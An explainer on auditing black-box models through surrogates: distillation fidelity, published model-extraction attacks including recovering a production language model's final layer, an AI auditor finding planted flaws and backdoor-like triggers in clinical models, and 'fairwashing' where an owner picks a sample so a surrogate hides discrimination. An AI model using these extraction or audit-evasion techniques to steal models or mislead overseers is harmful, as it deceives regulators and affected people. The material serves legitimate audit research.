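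Developers who use distillation to make a good small model often penalize it for wrong answers as well as for differing from the original model. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) left out the penalty for wrong answers in the main experiments of *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* to study imitation alone. Auditors should usually leave it out too, since it would train the surrogate to avoid the mistakes in the original model that they want to find.

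If the original returns only text, the surrogate learns to give a high probability to each token of the recorded response. This is a much weaker signal than token probabilities, because a single response does not show how likely the alternatives were. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude as returning no token probabilities, while Google's Gemini returns them for the 20 most likely tokens.

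### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate can be more accurate than the original and still be a poor copy. Suppose a lending model makes the right decision on 90 of 100 test applications, and an auditor has trained two surrogates:

| Model | Right decisions | Agreement with the original | Original's 10 errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | – | – |
| Surrogate A | 92 | 82 | 0 |
| Surrogate B | 88 | 98 | 10 |

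Surrogate A makes eight errors, all on applications that the original got right, so it disagrees with the original on 18 applications. Surrogate B repeats all ten of the original's errors and adds two, so it disagrees on only two. B is therefore the better surrogate for an audit, although it is less accurate than A.

The simplest measure of fidelity is the agreement rate in this table, which is the share of inputs on which both models give the same top answer. It doesn't measure how confident the models are, so the surrogate's 60% for "approve" would count as a perfect match for the original's 80%.

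Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ p(i) ln (p(i) / q(i)).

It is 0 if the two sets are identical. In the lending example it is about 0.09, the amount by which the surrogate's cross-entropy exceeds the minimum.

For numerical scores, auditors can use R-squared, which is 1 minus the surrogate's total squared error divided by the total squared variation of the original's scores around their mean. If the original scores four applicants 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the surrogate scores them 3, 4, 6 and 7, the squared errors add up to 2 and the variation to 20, so R-squared is 0.9. Despite this high R-squared, the surrogate gets one of the four decisions wrong if the lender approves only scores above 7.5.

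Free text is harder to compare. BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore uses a language model to match words by their meaning in context, and researchers often rescale it so that unrelated texts score about 0. Neither measure checks whether two responses reach the same conclusion. For example, "We can approve your application" and "We cannot approve your application" reach opposite conclusions but differ by a single word. An auditor who cares about decisions should extract the decision from each response and calculate the agreement rate.

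A high agreement rate may also have little to do with copying. Stanton and colleagues point out that a model with 75% accuracy and an unrelated model with 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of inputs, because both are usually right. To allow for this, they trained a second surrogate in the same way on a different original, then measured how well it agreed with the first original. These unrelated surrogates often agreed with the first original nearly as well as the surrogates trained on it.

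*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) shows that a copy can closely match its target without querying it. The target was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. A network trained on the public labels of 1.3 million other images reached 93.9% fidelity on a measure based on the five most likely labels. Replacing the public labels with the target's own answers raised fidelity to 94.6%. An auditor who reported only the second figure would credit the queries with agreement that was mostly there without them.

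### Recovering a model exactly

For some simple models, an auditor can calculate the parameters directly and does not need to train anything. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to do this for logistic regression, a common scoring formula. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the model's output p satisfies

ln (p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

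so each query gives one linear equation. There are three unknowns, and three well-chosen queries are enough. If x₁ measures income and x₂ measures debt, the results might be:

| Income, debt | Probability of approval | ln (p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 26.9% | −1 |
| 1, 0 | 73.1% | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 11.9% | −2 |

The first row gives b = −1. The second then gives w₁ = 2, and the third gives w₂ = −1. The auditor can now predict the output for every possible applicant. A model with d inputs needs d + 1 queries.

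If the system returned only "approve" or "refuse", with a cut-off at 50%, weights of 5 and −3 with b = −2 would fit the three answers equally well. Tramèr and colleagues found that copying some models took up to 100 times as many queries when the probabilities were hidden.

They also tested their methods on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts. With 650 to 4,013 queries, they produced copies that matched the originals on every input they tested. They measured errors on both realistic inputs and inputs chosen uniformly at random.

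Jagielski and colleagues extended exact recovery to small neural networks with one hidden layer. Their method relies on a common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. As an input moves along a straight line, the network's output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, which changes the slope. The researchers could work out that neuron's weights by comparing the slopes before and after the switch, but they needed outputs with 64-bit precision to do so.

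They also proved that some networks are impractical to copy by querying them. A network with only 12 neurons in each layer can give an unusual output on such a tiny share of its inputs that finding it takes on the order of 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, queries if each number in the input has 256 possible values. They proved that even for an auditor who has the weights of both models, checking whether the two always give the same output is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

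Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to recover part of a commercial language model. The model's last layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Every set of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of that layer's weight matrix, so a table of scores for many prompts has a rank of at most h. The researchers sent prompts until the rank stopped growing. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, it levelled off at 2,048, which is the model's true width, h.

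The layer itself can also be recovered from the same table of scores, except for a transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recovered the layer from OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. They had OpenAI's approval and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder.

The rest of the model remained hidden. Exact methods for ReLU networks make tiny changes to the input, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. Language models also contain components that these methods cannot handle, and are far larger than any network researchers had recovered. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that exact recovery from queries still depends on high-precision arithmetic and small or simple networks. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) combined partial recovery with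 training. The resulting copies of very small networks agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of test inputs, but two copies of image classifiers agreed on only 56% and 58%. Even these results required information from inside the originals that a real auditor would not have.

### A 2026 benchmark of six methods

Auditors of language models have to rely on training a surrogate. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of doing this. The original was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters, which the researchers treated as a black box that returned only text. Each surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, and each method was limited to 1,000 queries.

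The researchers measured accuracy on six public tests of knowledge and reasoning. To measure fidelity, they gave both models 3,000 held-out prompts, mostly real requests from chatbot users, and used rescaled BERTScore to compare the responses.

| Method | How it trains the surrogate | Accuracy | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | On complete responses | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | As SeqKD, then to prefer the original's responses to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
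| QEDKS | On complete responses to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | By comparing the original's responses with the surrogate's attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | To write responses that a second model cannot tell from the original's | 55.80% | 0.148 |
| Model Leeching | Only on answers picked out of the responses | 61.05% | 0.073 |

SeqKD and Model Leeching produced almost equally accurate surrogates, but their BERTScore similarity scores were 0.337 and 0.073. Liu and colleagues link the low score to Model Leeching's training data, which contains only the answer from each response. The surrogate can learn to solve a problem without learning to write like the original. An auditor studying tone or the reasons a system gives its users would learn little from such a surrogate. It might be adequate for an auditor who cares only about final answers, but BERTScore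 cannot show whether it is.

The researchers also repeated four of the methods with fewer and more queries:

| Method | Similarity, 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| QEDKS | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Model Leeching | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |

With SeqKD and SODA, accuracy hardly changed at 10,000 queries, but the surrogates repeated themselves more. The share of repeated four-word sequences in SeqKD's responses rose from 12% to 46%. An auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed this increase. The researchers did not adjust the main training settings for each number of queries, so better settings might have prevented it.

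With 100 queries, all four methods scored about 0.34, including Model Leeching, which never trains on complete responses. The most likely explanation is that the 8-billion-parameter model's outputs already closely resembled those of the larger model in the same family. The benchmark doesn't report a similarity score for the smaller model before training, so these figures don't show how much fidelity the queries added, if any. Auditors can avoid this problem by testing their surrogate before and after training.

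### Why surrogates differ from the original

Limited capacity does not fully explain why surrogates differ from their originals. A model with 8 billion parameters cannot store everything that one with 70 billion can, but Stanton and colleagues found large differences even when the surrogate had exactly the same design as the original. Agreement exceeded 99% for a small network that reads handwritten digits, but stayed below 80% for a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 categories, even after the researchers added many artificial images to the training data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise reports that networks trained to copy others of the same design always fell short of perfect fidelity.

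A larger surrogate does not necessarily match the original model more closely. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones agreed less with the original.

Stanton and colleagues identified optimisation as a main cause of poor fidelity. Training often failed to find weights that made the surrogate match the original, even on the training examples. In one experiment, agreement on those examples was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, because the surrogate could have used the original's own weights. When the researchers started the surrogate from a mixture of 37.5% original weights and 62.5% random ones, it reached nearly 100% agreement. With 25% or less, it settled on a worse solution.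 An auditor with only query access cannot start the surrogate that close to the original, because they do not have the original's weights.

Randomness in training also limits how closely a copy matches the original. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a clothing classifier on the same recorded answers, varying the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary test images, the copies reached 93.4% fidelity. Using the same starting weights and order as the original raised this only to 93.7%, because the graphics processors introduced small variations. On images of random pixels, the copies with different starting weights and order reached only 60.2%. An auditor can use this randomness to train several surrogates on the same answers, then query the original on inputs where the surrogates disagree.

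The choice of queries also affects how closely the copy matches the original. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, simple flips and crops of the training images gave 84.5% agreement on test images, and the best of the more elaborate alterations gave 86%. Random noise and unrelated images made the copies worse. Heavy alteration also made the training examples harder to match, and agreement on them fell to 60% with one combination of alterations.

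Queries help most when they focus on the behaviour the auditor wants to study. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT. Training on a large, broad collection of ChatGPT conversations did not improve the models' factual accuracy. But when they trained a model on about 6,000 factual questions and ChatGPT's answers, its accuracy on similar questions quickly approached ChatGPT's.

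Narrow imitation also works reasonably well on newer commercial models. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied the way models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade other models' responses. The best surrogates reached 73.3% accuracy at scoring responses, 87.0% at choosing the better of two and 71.6% at ranking several. Comparing two responses by an original model's own scores gave the same result as its direct choice 88.7% of the time on average, so even a perfect copy of the scores would mispredict about one direct choice in nine.

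The surrogate's pretraining, the general training it received before the audit, can be the hardest influence to notice. Gudibande and colleagues trained language models to imitate ChatGPT, and human raters judged about 70% of the best broad imitation's responses to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but they got many facts wrong. Starting from a larger base model improved them far more than adding ChatGPT conversations did. Open models have become much stronger since 2023, so the factual gap may now be smaller. But a surrogate still has to rely on what it learned elsewhere when the recorded responses don't cover a subject.

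A surrogate's pretraining can lead an audit to report a fault the original system doesn't have, or to miss one it does. Suppose a surrogate of a customer service chatbot writes colder replies to people with foreign names. The chatbot may do the same, or the surrogate may have learned this from the text someone else used to pretrain it. If the surrogate already wrote colder replies to these people before the auditor trained it, the finding is weak evidence about the chatbot. Pretraining may also have made the surrogate more polite than the chatbot, which would hide a real fault. The auditor could detect the false alarm by replaying the messages on the chatbot, but this would not reveal the hidden fault.

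### Do matching outputs mean matching internals?

An auditor has full access to the surrogate's weights, so could apply interpretability methods to it, which try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. The results would be useful evidence about the original only if the two models work in similar ways internally.

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, 3 × ReLU(2x) and 6 × ReLU(x) both give 6x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Networks can also store the same neurons in a different order. Biswas and colleagues describe both ambiguities, which no query can resolve. They matter little to an auditor, who could relabel or rescale the neurons and get the same explanation.

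Other differences change the explanation itself. A network can pass x straight to its output, or calculate

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which also equals x. The second network has one neuron for positive inputs and another for negative ones. An auditor who found these neurons in a surrogate might conclude that the original treats the two cases separately, when it makes no such distinction. Jagielski and colleagues give the more extreme example of a neuron that never affects the output, which a copy could contain or lack without anyone being able to tell. So even a surrogate that matched the original on every possible input would not prove how the original works.

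Real surrogates match the original's outputs only approximately, which leaves even more room for their mechanisms to differ. For each neuron they recovered, Biswas and colleagues had to work out on which side of a boundary it switches on. Without access to the original's weights, their search chose the wrong side for more neurons. Despite these internal errors, the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals.

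Stanton and colleagues compared internals directly, using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). It is 1 if two networks respond to a set of inputs with the same pattern of internal activity, allowing for rotation and overall scale. They trained some surrogates from the same initial weights as the original, before its training, and others from different random weights:

| Surrogate's starting weights | Agreement on test images | CKA, early layers | CKA, middle layers | CKA, late layers |
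|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.2% | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.885 |
| Same as the original's | 77.1% | 0.951 | 0.937 | 0.890 |

Sharing the starting weights made the internal activity slightly more similar but did not improve agreement. The CKA values were high even for networks that disagreed on 23% of test images. Two networks with the same design may develop similar activity because they handle the same kind of images, so a high CKA score does not show that a surrogate has copied the mechanism behind a fault.

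A language model's written reasoning gives a rough indication of how it reaches its answers, although the reasoning is still an output. Ramesh and colleagues used BLEU to compare the reasoning of surrogates and originals on mathematical problems. Surrogates that solved more problems did not follow the original's steps more closely, and the correlation between accuracy and similarity was near zero on several tests. An auditor who read a successful surrogate's reasoning could therefore be misled about how the original solved the same problem.

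These experiments used image classifiers, small networks and written reasoning. They do not test whether a feature that researchers find inside a surrogate language model also exists in the original. A match may be more likely if a company built its system by fine-tuning a public model and the auditor can start from the same model. Fine-tuning often changes weights only a little, so the surrogate might begin close enough to the original to reach a similar solution, as in Stanton and colleagues' experiment with mixed weights. But that mixture included the original's final weights, and sharing only its initial weights brought little benefit.

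A surrogate's internals can still suggest queries to send to the original system. If a surrogate of a lending system contains a neuron that responds to certain postcodes, the auditor can send the original system pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and see whether the answers differ.

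## Finding faults in scoring and prediction models through a surrogate

Many models that auditors examine are much simpler than language models. A credit-scoring model or a hospital's risk model takes a fixed list of inputs, such as age, income or blood pressure, and returns a single number. An auditor can imitate such a model with a formula and examine the terms one at a time. Surrogates should therefore be more likely to reveal faults in these models than in more complex ones.

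### Comparing scores with outcomes

Distill-and-Compare, which Tan and colleagues published in 2018, is an early method of this kind. It is for auditors who cannot query the system and have only a table of people's details, their scores and what happened to them later. The auditors compare a mimic model, which predicts the scores, with an outcome model, which predicts what happened.

Both models have the same additive form:

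prediction = constant + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each h is a curve showing how much one input contributes, and the models can also include terms for pairs of inputs. An auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's. If being 25 adds 1.0 in the mimic model and 0.6 in the outcome model, the original system seems to rate 25-year-olds 0.4 higher than the outcomes justify. The comparison works only if both models use the same scale, so the researchers first adjusted any scores that did not rise steadily with risk. For one of these, a Chicago police score for the chance of being involved in a shooting, the actual risk hardly changed below a score of 350, then rose sharply.

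The researchers could check the method on two of the systems because they already knew something about them. One was a published formula for the chance that someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The mimic model recovered all three values and gave every other input 0. The other was the Chicago score, for which the police said they used 8 of the 16 inputs in the data. The mimic model gave weight to those 8 and none to the rest, which included race and sex.

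Tan and colleagues then examined COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Their data, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected, covered fewer than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the effect of previous offences but differed on other inputs:

- The mimic model gave African American defendants a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes supported.
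- It gave women too high a risk and men too low a risk.
- It gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, although the outcome model showed the highest risk among the young.

The last finding depends on only about 200 defendants, the 3% of the sample aged 18 to 20. The researchers also warned that the recorded outcomes might reflect past discrimination against African Americans.

### Inputs missing from the auditor's data

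The mimic model was not very faithful to COMPAS. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and neither simpler nor more complex models did noticeably better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a lack of examples was probably not the main problem.

Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used inputs missing from ProPublica's data, and they devised a way to test for such inputs. Suppose COMPAS uses unemployment, the auditor's data omit it, and unemployed people reoffend more often. For an unemployed defendant, the mimic model will predict too low a score and the outcome model too low a chance of reoffending. Across many defendants, the two models' errors will therefore tend to be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three systems. The test cannot detect an input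 that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, and an auditor may be looking for such an input.

Missing inputs can also distort the curves for the inputs that remain. Rudin, Wang and Coker criticised Distill-and-Compare for this reason in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018). They identified 40 questionnaire items that feed into the COMPAS scores and could reconstruct only 15, even after adding court records. They had none of the 22 items about work, education and drug use.

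Suppose a score adds 2 points for unemployment and ignores age. If 60% of young defendants and 20% of older ones are unemployed, a surrogate that uses only age will give young defendants an average of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points and older ones 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. An auditor would then report an age effect of 0.8 points that does not exist.

Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of age instead. They assumed that the lowest score at each age belonged to someone with no other risk factors, so these scores showed the effect of age alone. They subtracted this effect and trained several models to predict what was left. Adding race reduced the best model's typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account, but only its maker could confirm this.

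The two findings about race do not necessarily conflict. Tan and colleagues included race as an input to the mimic model so that it would also capture indirect effects, such as those of questionnaire answers that vary with race. The mimic model therefore suggests that African American defendants received higher scores than white defendants with similar recorded details, but it cannot show why. Distill-and-Compare is still an option when auditors cannot query the system, but in more recent tests they could.

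### A test with planted flaws

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* describes a November 2026 audit in which an AI model was the auditor. The researchers used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes at six months from 25 facts recorded when each patient joined the trial, which gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models.

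Every flaw changed the model's log-odds, ln (p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a 50% risk to 27%.

| Planted flaw | What the researchers changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Group with too low a risk | Lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions | Women who had lost half their field of vision |
| Reversed effect | Made a known risk factor reduce the risk | Drowsiness |
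| Arbitrary step | Raised or lowered the log-odds by 1 above some value | Blood pressure above 159 |

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could run code it wrote and get predictions for any patients it made up, but it could not see the model or the planted flaw. The researchers checked Astra's code afterwards and found no attempt to look inside the models in these runs. It audited each model three times, and a typical audit took 16 minutes.

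Each reply had to contain a surrogate and a list of problems. The surrogate could use straight-line terms, products of two inputs and hinge terms. For example, the hinge term

0.05 × max(age − 75, 0)

adds nothing up to the age of 75 and 0.05 for each year after that. For comparison, the researchers fitted their own 42-term formula to each model. They calculated R-squared on patients who had joined the trial later, whose records had played no part in training the models.

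| Audited models | R-squared, Astra's surrogate | R-squared, researchers' formula | Problems Astra listed per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 4.1 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 11.8 |

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model much like those in Distill-and-Compare. Astra's surrogate had the higher R-squared for 28 of the 32 models.

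Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. It was credited with finding a flawed group only if the group it described largely overlapped with the real one. The three audits of each model always gave the same result, so the evidence amounts to 23 flaws found out of 24. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 80% to 99%.

The one flaw Astra missed was in a logistic regression that predicted death. The researchers had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. The disorder raised the log-odds of death by an average of 0.29 in the clean model, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and lowered them by the same amount in the flawed copy. This was the smallest of the eight reversed effects, and the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. Its size may not fully explain why Astra missed it, though. The reversal changed affected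 patients' log-odds by 0.58 on average, and in all three audits of a neural network Astra found a reversal that changed them by only 0.63.

A program that the researchers wrote to look for the flaws found all 24. They knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave the program a list of established risk factors. Astra had no such list and was not told that flaws had been planted, but the researchers asked it to report groups with the wrong risk, effects in the wrong direction and arbitrary steps, which were the three kinds they had planted. The study therefore does not show how well Astra would find a kind of fault that nobody had described.

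### Too many reported problems

Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. The researchers had set rules in advance for checking each report against the audited model. For example, a step had to change the average log-odds by at least 0.25. They expected about 10% of reports to fail, but 60% of the 1,089 checkable ones did. After seeing this, they looked more closely at the failures:

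| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: real on average, but too small | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports thus described something the model really did. Boosting machines and boosted trees make their predictions in small steps, and Astra listed many of these steps as problems. A real step of 0.1 in the log-odds may not matter to a doctor, but someone still has to sort through the list.

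Astra found the planted flaw in 69 audits of flawed models and listed it first in 68 of them. The first item was much less reliable when the model was clean. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, but the first one passed the check in only 6 of those 21. In another 11, the researchers could not find it in the model at all. An auditor who did not know whether a model was flawed would need to check even the first problem listed.

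These checks need only queries to the audited model, not records of patient outcomes. A program can run them before anyone reads the list.

### What the surrogate contributed

The results show that Astra could write a formula that predicted the model's answers (the R-squared figures) and could find faults with the help of queries (the detection rate). They do not show that the surrogates helped it find those faults. Each reply contained a surrogate and a list of problems, which the researchers scored separately. Astra could query the original model throughout, and it always wrote a surrogate when it looked for problems, so there is no result without a surrogate for comparison.

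Someone still has to find the faults that a faithful surrogate reproduces. If it copies a reversed effect perfectly, its formula will have a negative number where a doctor would expect a positive one, and somebody has to notice. That is harder in a long formula. Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, including about 25 products of two inputs, and the longest had 347. The researchers say that people can test such a surrogate, but that a clinician can't read it at a glance.

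A deliberately simple surrogate can be more useful for finding a fault, because its errors show where the original does something unexpected. Suppose a model gives patients over 65 these log-odds of dying:

| | Not a farmer | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Women | −0.8 | −2.0 |

The model's output for men who don't farm is −1.0. Farming adds 0.4 among men, and being a woman adds 0.2 among people who don't farm. An additive formula based on these three groups would predict −1.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.4 for women who farm, but the model's output for them is −2.0, which is 1.6 lower. A more flexible surrogate could match all four outputs and leave no error for the auditor to notice.

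The purpose-written program in the stroke study used this principle to find groups to which the model gave the wrong risk. It fitted a simple formula to the model's answers and looked for groups whose answers departed from it. It looked for arbitrary steps without a surrogate, by varying one input, averaging the model's answers and checking for a jump.

Even a surrogate that describes the model correctly may be wrong about patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A flexible model learns some of the noise in its training data, and a good surrogate reproduces that noise.

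### Queries compared with weights

Access to the weights made little difference in the stroke study. Astra's surrogates for the two clean neural networks had a mean R-squared of 0.951 when it could inspect the weights and 0.947 when it could only query the networks.

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), a companion study by the same researchers, examined this question more closely using simulated patients. The researchers trained networks to predict death after bleeding around the brain. The inputs included ten clinical facts and ten invented laboratory values. In some networks, they planted a relationship between laboratory values and death, such as a risk that starts to rise once one value exceeds 6. Medical knowledge could not help Astra guess these relationships. To succeed, it had to write a surrogate that reproduced the relationship in the right direction and with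 at least half its strength.

| What Astra could use | Size of networks | Relationships recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, and code to run calculations | 353 to 38,401 weights | 27 of 27 |
| Queries only, and code to run calculations | 3,457 and 38,401 weights | 12 of 12 |
| Weights only, without code | 3,457 weights | 8 of 12 |

With code, Astra reported none of these relationships in 21 runs on networks that lacked them. Without code, Astra reported that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned for the larger networks. It described how the network behaved around one typical patient and assumed the same pattern held everywhere.

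Liu and Yang also planted a more realistic fault. They trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. This lowered the group's log-odds by 1.6. With code, Astra identified almost exactly the right group in all six audits, three with the weights and three with queries only. On a network without the fault, it raised a false alarm in one of six audits, in which it had the weights. A simple search program, whose designers had known what form the fault would take, also found the group, taking under a second, but put the age limit at 70.

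Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to run experiments mattered more than access to the weights. Their networks were small and the faults they planted were simple, so this may not be true of larger systems. Repairing a fault still requires the weights, and Astra was worse at repairs than at audits.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, compared auditing from queries alone with auditing from weights alone, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor. Their networks had 433 weights and decided whether a physicist should review a radiotherapy request, according to four written rules. The researchers trained some networks to ignore a rule and others to apply a threshold 3 units too late. Claude identified these flaws in all 15 networks from the weights, without running any code, usually after many minutes. Using at most 150 queries per network,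 it also identified them in all five networks it tested, in two to three minutes each.

Neither approach reliably found hidden triggers. Claude found one of three from the weights and a different one with queries. It also had trouble confirming that a network was healthy. Working from the weights, it cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer.

Because the rules were exact, Nusrat and Nusrat also wrote them as a program and compared its decisions with those of each network on about 400,000 requests. The comparison separated all the flawed networks from the healthy ones in less than half a second. An auditor with such a precise standard can detect violations by testing the original against it, without a surrogate.

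### How a surrogate can hide discrimination

In these studies, the auditor had no reason to make the system look better than it was, but the system's owner might. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (explainable AI), show how an owner could use a surrogate to make discrimination hard to see. They imagine a bank that lends to elves with a high salary and never to ogres. A regulator asks for a decision tree, a surrogate made of yes-or-no questions, and limits the number of levels so that customers can read it. The bank chooses the applicants, and its decisions about them train the tree.

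A common training method begins with the question that best separates approvals from refusals. It measures how mixed each resulting group is with the Gini index. If a share p of the group gets a loan, the index is

1 − p² − (1 − p)².

The index is 0 if everyone in a group gets the same decision and 0.5 if half are approved. The method averages the index over the groups, weighted by their size, and chooses the question with the lowest average.

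Suppose the sample contains six elves and four ogres, and three of the elves and two of the ogres have a high salary. Only the three well-paid elves get loans.

- **Salary first:** three of the five high earners get loans, which gives 0.48, and none of the five low earners do, which gives 0. The average is 0.24.
- **Species first:** three of the six elves get loans, which gives 0.5, and none of the ogres do. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

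The tree therefore asks about salary first, although an applicant needs both a high salary and the right species to get a loan. If e is the share of elves and s is the share of high earners, and the two are independent, the averages differ by

2es(e − s).

Salary comes first whenever e is larger than s. The bank can therefore push the question about species further down by adding more elves to the sample. The same holds with more features. If they are independent, the tree starts with the one for which the fewest applicants have the favourable value. If species comes below the regulator's limit, it disappears from the tree.

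High overall fidelity does not rule this out. Suppose the bank submits 950 elves and 50 ogres, half of each group has a high salary, and the regulator allows only one question. The tree asks about salary and approves every high earner:

| Group | Applicants | Bank approves | Tree approves | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elves | 950 | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| Ogres | 50 | 0 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 475 | 500 | 97.5% |

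A regulator who looked only at the last row would see a very faithful surrogate that never mentions species.

The regulator can make this harder by choosing the sample. Wilhelm and Zweig show that with k independent features, species can come last only if the bank approves less than e^k of the applicants in the sample, where e is the share of elves. With three features and 80% elves, the limit is 0.8³, or about 51%. With equal numbers of elves and ogres, the limit falls to 12.5%, so the bank would have to turn away most of its customers.

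A balanced sample does not help as much if the discrimination is partial. Suppose the bank approves everyone with a high salary, nobody with a low salary, and, among applicants with a medium salary, only elves. Wilhelm and Zweig prove that even if half of all applicants have a medium salary, the tree need not begin with species. If a quarter have a low salary and a quarter a high one, asking whether the salary is low gives a lower average Gini impurity (0.333) than asking about species (0.375). A reader who assumes the first question is the most important will underestimate the discrimination. A deeper tree would still reveal it, since the complete tree has to ask about species somewhere.

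### Checking a surrogate for hidden discrimination

Wilhelm and Zweig suggest calculating the original system's approval rate for each group in a random set of applicants. If the bank never lends to ogres, the rates show this immediately. In the example with medium salaries, the rates would be 75% for elves and 25% for ogres. The gap equals the share of applicants with a medium salary, so if that share were only 2%, an auditor would need a much larger sample to detect the gap.

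Auditors can also measure the surrogate's fidelity separately for each group. The 50% agreement for ogres shows that the one-question tree does not describe how the bank treats them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists this check among the defences against fairwashing, the use of misleading explanations to make a model look fair. Some difference between groups is normal, because an imperfect surrogate rarely fits every group equally well. The check also misses a tree that reproduces every decision but asks about species at a level where readers pay little attention.

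Another defence is to compare the apparent fairness of many surrogates with similar fidelity. In the original elf example, a tree that starts with salary and one that starts with species can make the same decisions. A regulator who saw both would know that they can't judge a question's importance by its position in the tree. No known check rules out fairwashing altogether.

If the owner supplies the sample, the auditor should also check whether it resembles the people the system assesses. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies ways to alter an audit dataset so that a model appears to treat groups equally, and statistical tests that can detect the alterations. In the example above, if ogres made up 30% of the bank's applicants, a sample with only 5% should raise suspicion.

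The most direct check is to send the bank pairs of applications that differ only in species. If even one well-paid pair gets different results, species affects the decision, provided that the bank's answers are consistent and honest. But if the bank instead relies on something that varies with species, such as an applicant's neighbourhood, changing the species alone will have no effect. The auditor then has to compare approval rates for elves and ogres with similar salaries and find out which other inputs account for any difference.

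## Surrogates in audits of language models

The stroke models in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* took only 25 inputs, and surrogates could copy them closely. A language model accepts any text. A vocabulary as large as Qwen3-0.6B's allows more than 10¹⁰³ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and each can lead to many different responses. An auditor therefore cannot collect enough responses to copy all of the model's behaviour.

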